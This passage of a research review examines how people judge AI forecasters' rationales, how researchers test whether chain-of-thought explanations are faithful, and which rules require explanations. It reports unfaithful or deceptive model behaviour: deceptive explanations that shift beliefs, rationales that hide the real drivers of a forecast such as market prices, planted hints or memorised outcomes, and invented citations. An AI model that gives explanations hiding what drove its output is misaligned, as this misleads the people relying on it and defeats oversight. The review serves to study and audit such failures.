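| Against the answer | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.97 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument made people worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though judging the answers took no expert knowledge. But participants rated each answer separately, and seeing the alternatives might have helped them. The ratings without arguments, used for comparison, also came from different people in an earlier study.

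Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which found that language models can persuade as effectively as people, depending on what they write and how. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found GPT-4 more persuasive than a human in conversation. Other experiments suggest that messages based on logical reasoning persuade people more than emotional ones. If so, base rates and careful qualifications could make a forecast more convincing even when they have little to do with how the system produced it.

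Persuasion can improve accuracy, since most members of the public would do better by accepting the best AI forecasts than by trusting their own judgment. But a rationale could be just as persuasive when it is designed to mislead or when the system has misread the question. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

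### Better ways to present the advice

One proposed remedy is to have people give their own answer before they see the AI's. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested this order and measured how often people switched when the AI disagreed with them. People with experience of AI switched 47.1% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 32.3% of the time when the AI misled them. For people new to AI, the figures were 51.0% and 40.2%. When the newcomers read written explanations, their switching rates rose to 76.7% and 73.3%, a difference of only 3.4 points. Answering first didn't protect them from persuasive text. It may still have helped somewhat, but the experiment had no group that saw the AI's suggestion first for comparison.

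In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which students answered three times, the students least confident in their first answer adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when it disagreed with them, and the most confident did so 36% of the time. Switching less often when confident is sensible if confident people are usually right, but overconfident people who commit to an answer first may reject good advice.

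Another remedy is to show arguments for both sides, but the results of two tests are discouraging. The experiments by Koriat and colleagues gave a reason to try this, since people's calibration improved when they thought of reasons against their own answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people saw which of two answers a language model had guessed, either alone or with arguments for each answer. They were right 73% of the time with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. In the study by Palta and colleagues, people who read both sides were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read no arguments. When each answer gets a paragraph, a weak case for the wrong one can look as substantial as a strong case for the right one.

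A system could also express more doubt when it is less sure. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by keeping only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability. For these responses, people estimated the model's accuracy more realistically and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers were no more accurate, probably because they didn't know enough to find a better answer when the model was unsure. Knowing when to distrust a forecast is more useful to someone who can postpone the decision or ask another forecaster.

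Links to sources might help readers check a rationale, but the people who most need to check it may not use them. In an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations (a correlation of 0.26) and less on the underlying evidence (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These weak correlations don't show that trust causes people to skip the evidence, but they suggest that links mainly help readers who are already skeptical. A permanent disclaimer may reach more people. According to Marusich and colleagues, Bo and colleagues compared several remedies and found that such a disclaimer tended to improve people's decisions about when to rely on an AI, while other remedies reduced excessive reliance but made people take longer.

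It may sometimes be better not to ask people to judge the AI's advice. In their experiment with 100 students, Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This rule would have solved 69.5% of the visual puzzles, compared with 60.5% for students who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. The rule still needs a test with new people, because the researchers calculated its score afterwards from those students' answers. It also requires probabilities that reflect how reliable the AI is. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the law-school questions, so a similar rule would have accepted many of its mistakes.

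## Tests of whether an AI's rationale is faithful

An AI's rationale is faithful if it describes what actually moved the forecast. Readers can judge whether a rationale sounds convincing and, with some work, check whether its claims are true. Faithfulness is harder to assess, and testing it usually requires changing the system's input to see whether the forecast responds as the rationale implies.

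### True and convincing but unfaithful

Suppose an AI gives a 30% chance that the parliament from the first section will pass its budget by June 30. Its rationale cites the base rate of 3 in 12 years, the coalition's new majority and the finance committee's failure to schedule a vote. All of this is correct, and an expert would find the argument sensible. But the AI's search also returned a betting market's price of 29%, and the AI would have said about 30% whatever the committee had done.

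If the committee then schedules a vote, someone who believed the rationale will expect the forecast to rise sharply, but it will stay near 30% until the market moves. A statistician who averages this forecast with the market price will count the market twice. The example is plausible, since GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench followed the market prices in its input almost perfectly.

A rationale can also be faithful but false. If the system had misread the record as 3 budgets in 6 years, relied on that figure and cited it, a reader could catch the mistake and discount the forecast.

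### Removing and adding evidence

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on a forecasting model. The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a small language model with extra training in forecasting. It reads a question and a few news articles, writes out its reasoning, and gives a short answer with the probability that it is right. One question was which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence.

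The researchers first tried evidence ablation, removing one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions to see what changed. This gave 1,303 pairs of prompts that differed by one article. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities. To measure changes in the reasoning, they compared the words and character sequences in the texts, allowing for how much the texts varied between runs of the same prompt.

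Removing an article moved the probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of the 1,303 pairs. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between runs of the same prompt. Across all pairs, the correlation between the change in probability and the change in reasoning was only 0.22.

The true rate of silent influence could be higher or lower than 23%. The test counts reasoning as changed when its wording differs, even if it never reveals that the article mattered, which makes the rate too low. But replacing "likely" with "unlikely" reverses an argument while barely affecting the measure, which makes the rate too high. The test can also miss a changed answer, because the probability it tracks is the model's confidence in whichever answer it gives. If removing an article changes the answer from one court to another and both get 60%, the test records no shift.

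Three runs per prompt are also very few. Even if none of the articles had any effect, two averages of three runs would differ by more than 5 points about 35% of the time if the stated probability varied between runs of the same prompt with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The researchers observed the same share. When an article has no effect, a faithful model's reasoning should stay the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, argues more generally that tests of faithfulness should allow for variation between runs.

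In the second experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet write one misleading article for each of 489 questions, inserted it into the prompt, and had Claude judge whether the reasoning mentioned it.

| What the forecasting model did | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Adopted the false article and cited it | 81.2% |
| Mentioned it but resisted it | 14.7% |
| Adopted it without mentioning it | 2.5% |
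| Neither adopted nor mentioned it | 1.6% |

The model was very easy to mislead, but its rationales usually cited the article that had misled it. A question counted as citing the article if any of its three runs cited it. When runs are counted separately, 3.8% of those that adopted the article did not mention it, which is still low.

This doesn't contradict the ablation result, because a misleading article written for the test probably stands out more than one real article among several. Real articles often repeat each other. If three of them report the committee's delay and the researchers remove one, the model may become slightly less sure but still give the same reason. Its reasoning would then be right about the cause without showing how much each source contributed.

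### What internal probes can show

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would turn out to be right. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

Across 1,792 cases from both experiments, changes in a probe's reading correlated at 0.57 with changes in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. The researchers contrast this correlation with the 0.22 for the reasoning text. The comparison is skewed in the probe's favor because the 0.22 comes only from the ablation experiment, while the 0.57 also includes the false articles, which may have caused larger shifts that were easier to track. In the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed, the probe's reading still moved in the same direction as the probability 79% of the time.

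The probe does less than the researchers' name for it, "lie detector", suggests. Anyone who removes an article can already see that the probability has moved, and the probe only confirms that something inside the model changed too. It doesn't identify which article mattered or why, so it can't supply a reason that the rationale leaves out.

Probes are more clearly useful for calibration. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, its answers were right 70% of the time. On average, its stated confidence was 9.3 points away from the share of answers that were right, compared with 4.4 points for the probe's estimate. The probe was no better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. It also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell forecasts from closed models rarely give to customers. Some of the researchers work at Goodfire, which develops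 tools of this kind, so a replication by others would be valuable.

### Answers without reasoning

If a model gives the same answer without reasoning, the reasoning may have had little effect on that answer. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger model from the same family, using a method they call forced answering. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer at once.

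The model's immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets from a different news source. Its confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning (the correlation was 0.90 on the main set). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set and by less on the other two.

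Not all of the differences in answers show an effect of reasoning, because a model can also give different answers when it is run repeatedly on the same question. On average, the smaller model gave its most common answer to a question in between 30% and 66% of runs, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed, so 67% agreement is high by comparison.

This result may not apply to more complex systems. The Eternis model received its articles in advance, so its reasoning could not affect what it read. In Bridgewater's system, each agent uses its reasoning to decide what to search for as it goes, so removing that reasoning would change its evidence and quite possibly its forecast.

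### An accurate summary that did not cause the answer

A rationale can be faithful even if the system produced its answer first. An experienced doctor may recognize measles at a glance and then list the fever, the rash and the spots inside the mouth. If the doctor would have reached a different diagnosis without those signs, the list accurately explains the diagnosis, even though writing it did not affect the diagnosis. Similarly, when a system takes the median of five runs, a summary written afterwards can correctly name the evidence all five relied on.

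Forced answering therefore tests whether the text helps to produce the answer, and ablation tests whether the text correctly reports what the answer depends on. A model could fail one test and pass the other. Sarfati and colleagues show that the forecasts they tested mostly don't need the written reasoning, but this would be no reason to distrust the reasoning if it named the right evidence. The ablation result is more worrying for readers, though it is also less certain.

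Other researchers have edited the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes removing one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 advanced models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, this changed the answer less than 18% of the time. Some models with more training in step-by-step reasoning depended more on the text. But the tasks were school mathematics and judging whether a review was positive, and a model hardly needs written reasoning to recognize "very, very slow" as a complaint. An answer can also stay the same when a sentence is removed because other sentences make the same point.

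Conversely, written reasoning can determine a forecast and still omit what shaped the reasoning. Suppose a user mentions expecting the budget to pass, and the model then looks only for arguments that it will pass. Those arguments may produce its 80% forecast, but the rationale won't mention the user's remark.

### Planted hints

Much of the general research on faithfulness concerns influences of this kind. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum post critical of how people use their result, they compared similar prompts with and without such a feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but none of the explanations mentioned it.

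*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions for models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that didn't acknowledge the hint was longer on average than reasoning that did, so readers shouldn't assume that a longer rationale is more faithful.

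Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted them better than its size did. The rates also depend on the classification method. In related work, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognized, but a simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves most things out. Either way, someone who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint. This matters particularly for forecasts, because users usually see a short rationale and not the full chain of thought.

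Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. In some models, more than half of the explanations that the tests labeled unfaithful were faithful by other measures. Letting models use more computation also made them mention hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Hints that the text did not mention could still affect the answer through the text, as in the example of the user's remark.

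The objection is a good one, but whether an omission matters depends on what the reader needs. A forecast depends on thousands of things the model learned in training, and readers don't need them all listed. If the model took its number from a betting price, however, a rationale that doesn't mention the price leaves out what the reader most needs to know.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

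Advanced models are now misled by planted hints less often, which makes such tests less informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a model's explanation helps predict what it will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, choices between two options, such as whether an employee with a certain age, job and salary would soon quit. Other models then predicted the tested model's answer for a slightly different employee, with and without reading its explanation of the original answer.

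The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped. The score can't reach 100% if a model answers the same question differently from run to run, but Mayne and colleagues estimate that this inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall in the two models they checked.

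These explanations may convey common sense about the task more than anything specific to the model. The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and the scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. In all five model families, the substitute was 88% to 95% as useful as the model's own explanation. The models' own explanations kept a small but consistent advantage, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

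Explanations also misled every predictor in about 5% to 15% of cases. Given a choice between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women, GPT-5.2 let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that the car was heading for the women, GPT-5.2 steered it into the men. A reader could not have suspected this from the first explanation, which was reasonable.

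Most of these predictors were models, and none of the tasks involved reading the news. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar experiment that included human readers, and Mayne and colleagues say its results were also positive.

Looking inside a model doesn't seem to help predict which prompt edits will change its behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behavior from real conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, the model Gemma described the range of a random-number function wrongly in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked a second model to predict which edits would matter. Three tools that describe a model's activations in words did not improve the second model's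 predictions, because the descriptions almost never stated what caused what.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see the result. For forecasts, this is a strong argument for ablation over more elaborate tools. It also fits the position of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They would keep using written reasoning to communicate with models and monitor them, but would not accept it as an explanation without further checks. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) gives somewhat more reason for optimism, reporting experiments that suggest the text may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

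### Checking the sources

Some checks need only the forecast and its rationale, or the ability to ask the system more questions. The simplest is to open the links in the rationale. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten AI systems had cited. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not work. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no record of 3% to 13% of the addresses, so those pages probably never existed, although some may have been real because the archive is incomplete.

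Two systems that write long research reports invented a larger share of their links (10.7%) than eight systems that ran a simple search (4.8%), so more citations don't make a rationale more reliable. Most of these models were from 2025. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for testing links, the share of broken links in their final answers fell below 1%.

A link may work but lead to a source that doesn't support the claim. An auditor has to find the relevant passage, compare it with the claim and decide whether the source is reliable. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, no current benchmark checks all of these steps. Even a reliable source that supports the claim may have played no part in the forecast, since a system can choose a number first and then search for articles that agree with it.

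*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun et al., 2026) scores a system's sources and reasoning separately from its answer. After a question resolves, an AI agent reconstructs which events led to the outcome. The researchers then check whether the system cited relevant sources and identified the most important events. With access to search, six models answered 68.8% of the questions correctly on average. When they also had to make their reasoning explicit by drawing a diagram of causes, accuracy fell to 64.4%. The diagrams included only 9.8% of the key events, though the matching rules were strict.

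These scores measure how good the reasoning looks in hindsight, not whether it is faithful. A system could name all the right events but base its probability on something else, or accurately report the reasons it used, only for them to turn out not to matter.

### Checking linked forecasts

Forecasts on related questions should be logically consistent. A system that gives the budget a 30% chance of passing by June 30 should give it a 70% chance of not passing by then. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned ten such rules into automatic tests. Researchers can run these tests before the outcome is known, which makes them attractive for questions that resolve years from now.

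*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures how much money someone could make for certain by betting against a model's probabilities. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range and a 38.33% chance that it would fall in the next. These add up to 78.33%, but the model gave 81.67% for the two ranges together. If each winning bet paid one dollar and the model's probabilities were used as prices, someone who bought the two separate bets and sold the combined one would make 3.34 cents whatever the stock did, or about 1.1 cents for each dollar at stake.

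All 15 models tested produced such contradictions. The worst model was about 100 times less coherent than the best, although all the models had similar Brier scores (between 0.197 and 0.216). Adding irrelevant details to the prompt made one model's contradictions up to ten times larger. Adding a relevant news headline also made them worse, which is a concern for systems that search the news.

In both studies, more coherent models tended to be more accurate. But Paleka and colleagues found that adjusting forecasts to satisfy some of the rules did not make them more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar also note that a forecaster can be perfectly coherent while being certain of something absurd.

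These tests usually compare forecasts with each other, but they can also check a rationale. Suppose a system forecasts whether a budget will pass and writes in its rationale that the probability would rise to 60% if the committee schedules a vote by June 10. An auditor can ask the system, in separate sessions, how likely the committee is to do so and how likely the budget is to pass if it doesn't. The average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each case is, should equal the original forecast. If it doesn't, the stated reason is inconsistent with that forecast.

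### Checking dates in backtests

Developers often support accuracy claims with backtests, in which a system forecasts past events as if they had not yet happened. Facts from after the simulated forecast date can leak in through the model's memory or its searches. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a model may recall the outcome of any question that resolved before its training data ended.

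Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leaks in the rationale. Their program splits the rationale into single claims, finds the earliest date on which each could have been public, and estimates how much each affected the forecast. To estimate the effect, it reruns the model with different subsets of the claims and computes each claim's Shapley value, which is its average effect over all the orders in which the claims could be added.

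Suppose a model forecasts 50% with no claims, 60% with claim A, 70% with claim B and 90% with both. A adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 15 points. B adds 20 or 30, so its value is 25. If B dates from after the date the model is supposed to be forecasting from, 62.5% (25/40) of the claims' combined effect on the forecast comes from leaked information.

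Zhang and colleagues found that limiting searches to earlier dates did not prevent leaks. Search engines often record the wrong publication date, and websites update old pages. On questions that resolved after the models' training ended, so that the models could not have remembered the outcome, leaked claims still accounted for 17% to 19% of the weight. When the researchers had a program check each claim and discard the leaked ones, that share fell to between 3% and 4%.

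The method depends on correct dates. In *TEMPO* (2026), a related project, the forecasting model states a date for each piece of evidence, and another model checks whether that date is plausible. For example, a company's annual results can't predate the end of its financial year. But *TEMPO* treats undated claims as free of leaks, so it can miss some.

A more serious problem is that a leaked outcome can affect the forecast without appearing in the rationale. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only what was known before January 2023, then had them forecast 477 questions that resolved later. The models did much better on questions that resolved before their training ended. The instruction removed only 48% of this advantage.

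The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. These resolved before DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ended but after GPT-5.1's did. DeepSeek did better, with a Brier score of 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that resolved after both models' training data ended.

The written reasoning gave almost no sign of this. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written reasoning contained no facts from after the pretended date. Yet these models' Brier scores were 0.097 better on the questions they could have seen, compared with 0.067 for the other models. This is a clear case of unfaithful reasoning in forecasts, and no check of the text alone would catch it. It also casts doubt on whether Zhang and colleagues' final forecasts rest only on approved claims, as they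 say, since the model that combines those claims may still have memorized the outcome. Testing only on questions that resolve after training ended avoids memorized outcomes, and testing on events that haven't happened yet also avoids leaks from searches.

### An audit of one forecast

Suppose the system that gave the 30% forecast for the budget had read four documents: a parliamentary record, an article about the coalition, an article about the finance committee and the market page. In its rationale, it mentions the first three and writes that its forecast would be 60% if the committee scheduled a vote by June 10. An auditor can check this rationale by running the system with different inputs. The table shows what the auditor could learn from each check, including two that need more access.

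| Check | Could catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open the sources | An invented record, or a count that should be 5 in 12 | A correct count that had no effect on the forecast |
| Ask linked questions | A reason that doesn't fit the number | An invented reason that fits it |
| Remove documents | A document that mattered but isn't in the rationale | A fact that also appears in another document |
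| Edit a document | A stated cause that has no effect | How the system would respond if the other documents changed too |
| Check dates in past tests | A rationale that quotes a later vote | An outcome the model remembers but doesn't mention |
| Skip the reasoning | A number that doesn't depend on the written argument | Whether the argument still names the right evidence |
| Read an internal probe | Overconfidence | The reasons for the forecast |

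The record exists and shows 3 budgets in 12 years, so the source check finds nothing wrong. But the answers to the linked questions are inconsistent with the forecast. The system gives a 40% chance that the committee will schedule a vote by June 10, and a 25% chance that the budget will pass if the committee doesn't. Together with the 60% in the rationale, these imply that the budget has a 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 25% = 39% chance of passing, which is 9 points above the system's forecast. The auditor can't tell from this which of the numbers is wrong.

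Next, the auditor removes each document in turn and runs every version 20 times. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 7 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Removing the record lowers the average forecast from 30% to 29%, and removing either article raises it to 31%, so these changes could be due to chance. Removing the market page raises the average to 46%, which is too large a change to be due to chance.

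The auditor then rewrites the committee article to report a vote on June 8. The rationale implies a forecast of about 60%, but the actual forecast rises only to 33%. This gap alone is weak evidence that the rationale is unfaithful, because a real market would react to such news, and a sensible forecaster might doubt an article that the market seemed to ignore. So the auditor removes the market page and repeats the edit, and the forecast rises from 46% to 63%.

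The system responds to the committee's schedule only when it has no market price to follow. The auditor can tell readers that the 30% comes mainly from the market and that they shouldn't treat it as an independent estimate. The forecast may still be good, since the market price could well be accurate.

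## Rules in force and the case for and against a requirement

Companies that sell AI forecasts rarely have to allow an audit like that one, and most forecasters don't have to give reasons. The main exception is Metaculus, which since July 2024 has counted a bot's forecast only if it comes with a rationale. US intelligence agencies and the European Union have similar rules for other kinds of prediction.

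### Metaculus's rule

Metaculus's first bot tournament, which offered $30,000 in prizes, required each bot to post its rationale as a comment on the question. Metaculus hid these comments from other competitors until the question closed, 24 hours after it opened, and then made them public. It didn't score the rationales. Prize winners also had to hand over their code or describe how their bots worked.

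The rule was a compromise. Metaculus wrote in its announcement that it wanted to understand the bots' "chain-of-thought reasoning", but it didn't want to put off makers with trade secrets by forcing everyone to reveal their prompts. A posted comment can differ from the chain of thought, and the 2024 rules included no check that the comment had anything to do with the forecast. A maker could have complied by having a cheap model write a plausible paragraph after the forecast was made.

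The comment requirement still applied in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, which had a prize pool of $58,000. By then, makers also had to let Metaculus inspect their code. An inspector can see whether a program writes its comment before or after it produces its forecast, which readers of the comment can't. Metaculus mentioned no change to the comment rule when it announced the summer 2026 season.

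The rule resembles the one in Srinivasan and colleagues' model, where a supervisor ignores any report without reasons. In the model, though, later experts read the earlier rationales and so avoid counting the same evidence twice. Metaculus's bots couldn't do this in 2024, because the comments stayed hidden until it was too late to revise a forecast. The comments could only help people understand the bots and improve them for later questions.

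Even an honest comment may not match the number the bot submits. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that 86% of the prize winners surveyed after the fall 2025 season combined several forecasts, and 38% set a maximum and minimum for their forecasts. Suppose a bot's five runs give 96%, 97%, 97%, 98% and 99%, and its maker has capped its forecasts at 95%. The bot will submit 95%, but if it posts the reasoning from one of the 97% runs, readers will see an argument for 97%.

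No one seems to have published a study of what the bots' comments contain. Metaculus's own analyses use scores, survey answers and, in its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, logs of how each bot behaved. The material for such a study exists. In spring 2026, 173 bots could forecast on 297 scored questions, which would produce about 51,000 comments if every bot answered every question. Karvetski and colleagues scored slightly more human rationales than that for about $400, although bots' comments may be longer and cost more to score. The same method would show whether mentioning a base rate is a sign of accuracy in bots, as it tends to be in people.

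A few people do read the comments. For *Programming Prescience* (2026), Dhawka, Wilson and Head interviewed 15 makers of prize-winning bots. Two said they read rival bots' comments, and one of the two took ideas from them. All 15 looked at their own bots' output, but once a bot was running, several did so mainly when a forecast looked strange. One complained of having to read "pages and pages of, you know, AI slop" to find anything useful.

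### Where numbers are enough

ForecastBench ranks AI systems by the accuracy of their probabilities, and traders on betting markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi don't have to explain their bets. Requiring traders to give reasons would probably hurt a market, because it would drive away those with the best information. Someone who knows that a minister is about to resign, for example, can profit by betting on it only until everyone else finds out.

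Metaculus doesn't require all its human forecasters to explain their forecasts either, but it hires its professional forecasters for their track records and for a history of describing their reasons clearly.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site formerly called INFER, encourages people who use AI to help with their rationales to research a topic with a chatbot and ask it for gaps in their argument. Under the site's guidance, they should also check the chatbot's facts, credit it, and not let it replace their own perspective and authorship.

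The site's example is a May 2022 forecast that gave an 11% chance that Vladimir Putin would stop being president of Russia before March 2023. The forecaster had added 7 points for ill health, 1 for a popular uprising, half of 5 for a revolt by the elite and half of 2 for resignation. Claude usefully objected that several of these numbers had no evidence behind them. It also suggested that Putin might lose an election, but none was due until after the question closed.

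RAND's guidance also recommends asking an AI where to add signposts such as "When looking at base rates…", because top forecasters often use them. Adding these signposts makes a rationale easier to follow but makes the text less useful for telling forecasters apart.

Metaculus (2025) similarly allows AI tools in competitions for people, as long as the final forecasts reflect the participants' own decisions and understanding. Both organizations have to rely mostly on participants' honesty, because nobody can tell from a polished paragraph how much of the thinking its author did.

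### The US intelligence standard

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets out the most detailed duty to explain forecasts in *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive covers analytic products from all of these agencies. Congress required regular reviews of analysts' work in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

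Under the directive, analysts must describe their sources and say how credible they are. They must separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and give the basis for their uncertainty. Where appropriate, they must also list developments that would change their judgment. If a major judgment differs from an earlier one, they must explain what new information or reasoning led to the change.

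The directive requires less of the forecast itself. It assigns standard terms to seven ranges of probability, and "unlikely" covers 20% to 45%. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 45% gets 0.20, so anyone scoring an "unlikely" has to guess which probability the analyst meant. Accuracy is one of the nine standards for analysts' work, but the directive doesn't require anyone to compare forecasts with outcomes. In the ACE tournament's accountability experiment, only the people judged on both their reasoning and their Brier scores wrote persuasive rationales with little loss of accuracy.

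ICD 203 doesn't mention AI, but it would still apply to an AI forecast that an analyst used in a report, because it requires analysts to identify the sources and methods behind their judgments. An analyst who bought a 30% forecast with no rationale from a company could describe the company's track record, but little else.

### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the EU's AI Act also require explanations. Article 13 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the organizations using them can interpret the output. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Under Article 86, if an organization uses such a system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask the organization to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

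Neither article requires a written rationale for each forecast, and both apply only to high-risk systems. For Article 86, these are systems with uses listed in an annex to the Act, including employment, education, law enforcement and, as National Law Review (2026) notes, credit assessment. A bank's prediction that a customer will default on a loan is therefore covered. A forecast of whether a parliament will pass its budget or a war will break out generally isn't, however many people it affects.

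The EU postponed much of this in July 2026 with its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the part of the Act that contains Article 13 will apply to the uses in the annex from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, the new date is August 2, 2028.

Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in a different part of the Act. Under the amended Article 113, the Act has applied since August 2, 2026, apart from the listed exceptions, so the right seems to be in force already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone could use the right before then.

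### Arguments for a duty

People complained about missing rationales long before AI systems could forecast well. Forecasting websites would publish a probability without the sources, base rates or calculations behind it, and critics said this kept academics, journalists and officials from using the forecasts. Tournaments made the problem worse because forecasters do best by spreading their time over dozens of questions, so they have little reason to study one question deeply and write up what they learn.

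Users most need reasons when they have no track record to judge by. Suppose one system gives each of many possible disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. Even if the first system is right, about 300 independent questions would have to resolve before there was a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. Questions about the year 2100 would resolve too late to help anyone who has to decide now.

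People are not very good at judging forecasts by their reasons. Raters in the ACE tournament gave scores that were almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts, and months of written debate about existential risk barely changed either side's views. Rationales therefore can't replace a track record, but they do let readers check facts and find the assumption they disagree with. This works best when the rationale contains a calculation, because readers can change one number and see how the forecast changes. For example, someone who thinks Putin's risk from ill health was 3 percentage points, not 7, can change that number and get 7% instead of 11%.

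Another argument is that rationales help auditors find mistakes. One maker told Dhawka and colleagues about a bot that was almost certain Google's stock would rise above a given price because it had done so before. Another maker's worst failure came from a misread foreign-language website. Metaculus reports that bots often mistake open questions for resolved ones. A sentence or two of honest rationale would expose most of these errors.

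Other errors leave no trace in the rationale. A third maker had a bug that sometimes replaced part of the bot's instructions with the wrong text. The models answered anyway, probably much less accurately, and nothing looked broken. An auditor would need a log of everything the models received to find that bug. The maker of one of the best bots said the bot generates 10 megabytes of logs per forecast, which is more than a million words if it is all plain text. An auditor would have to search such a log with a program.

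Rationales can also give other forecasters evidence to build on. The same maker described a question about the number of "Freedom Cities" on a website. The bot took a picture of the page and counted 29 dots. It found that the page dated from 2022 and that, according to LinkedIn, its author had changed jobs around the time the updates stopped. It gave 29 a probability of 90% because nobody seemed likely to add another city. Anyone forecasting a related question could use these facts. The maker now includes the case in the bot's prompt as an example.

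A discovery like this is easy to miss among the comments of 173 bots. AI readers can read them all, but they may do worse than a simple average of the forecasts, as in Bridgewater's experiments. It would probably help if bots listed new facts and links separately from their arguments, so others could check and reuse them without reading the rest.

The argument from fairness is that people affected by a decision need an explanation to contest it. If a bank refuses someone a loan because it recorded their income as €2,000 a month when they earn €3,000, they need to know about that error. The system's track record of being right about 90% of customers doesn't help them much, because they are disputing one case. But an explanation helps only if it names the information that changed the decision. If the bank cites a late payment when the income figure was decisive, the applicant will spend weeks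 contesting the wrong thing.

### Arguments against a duty

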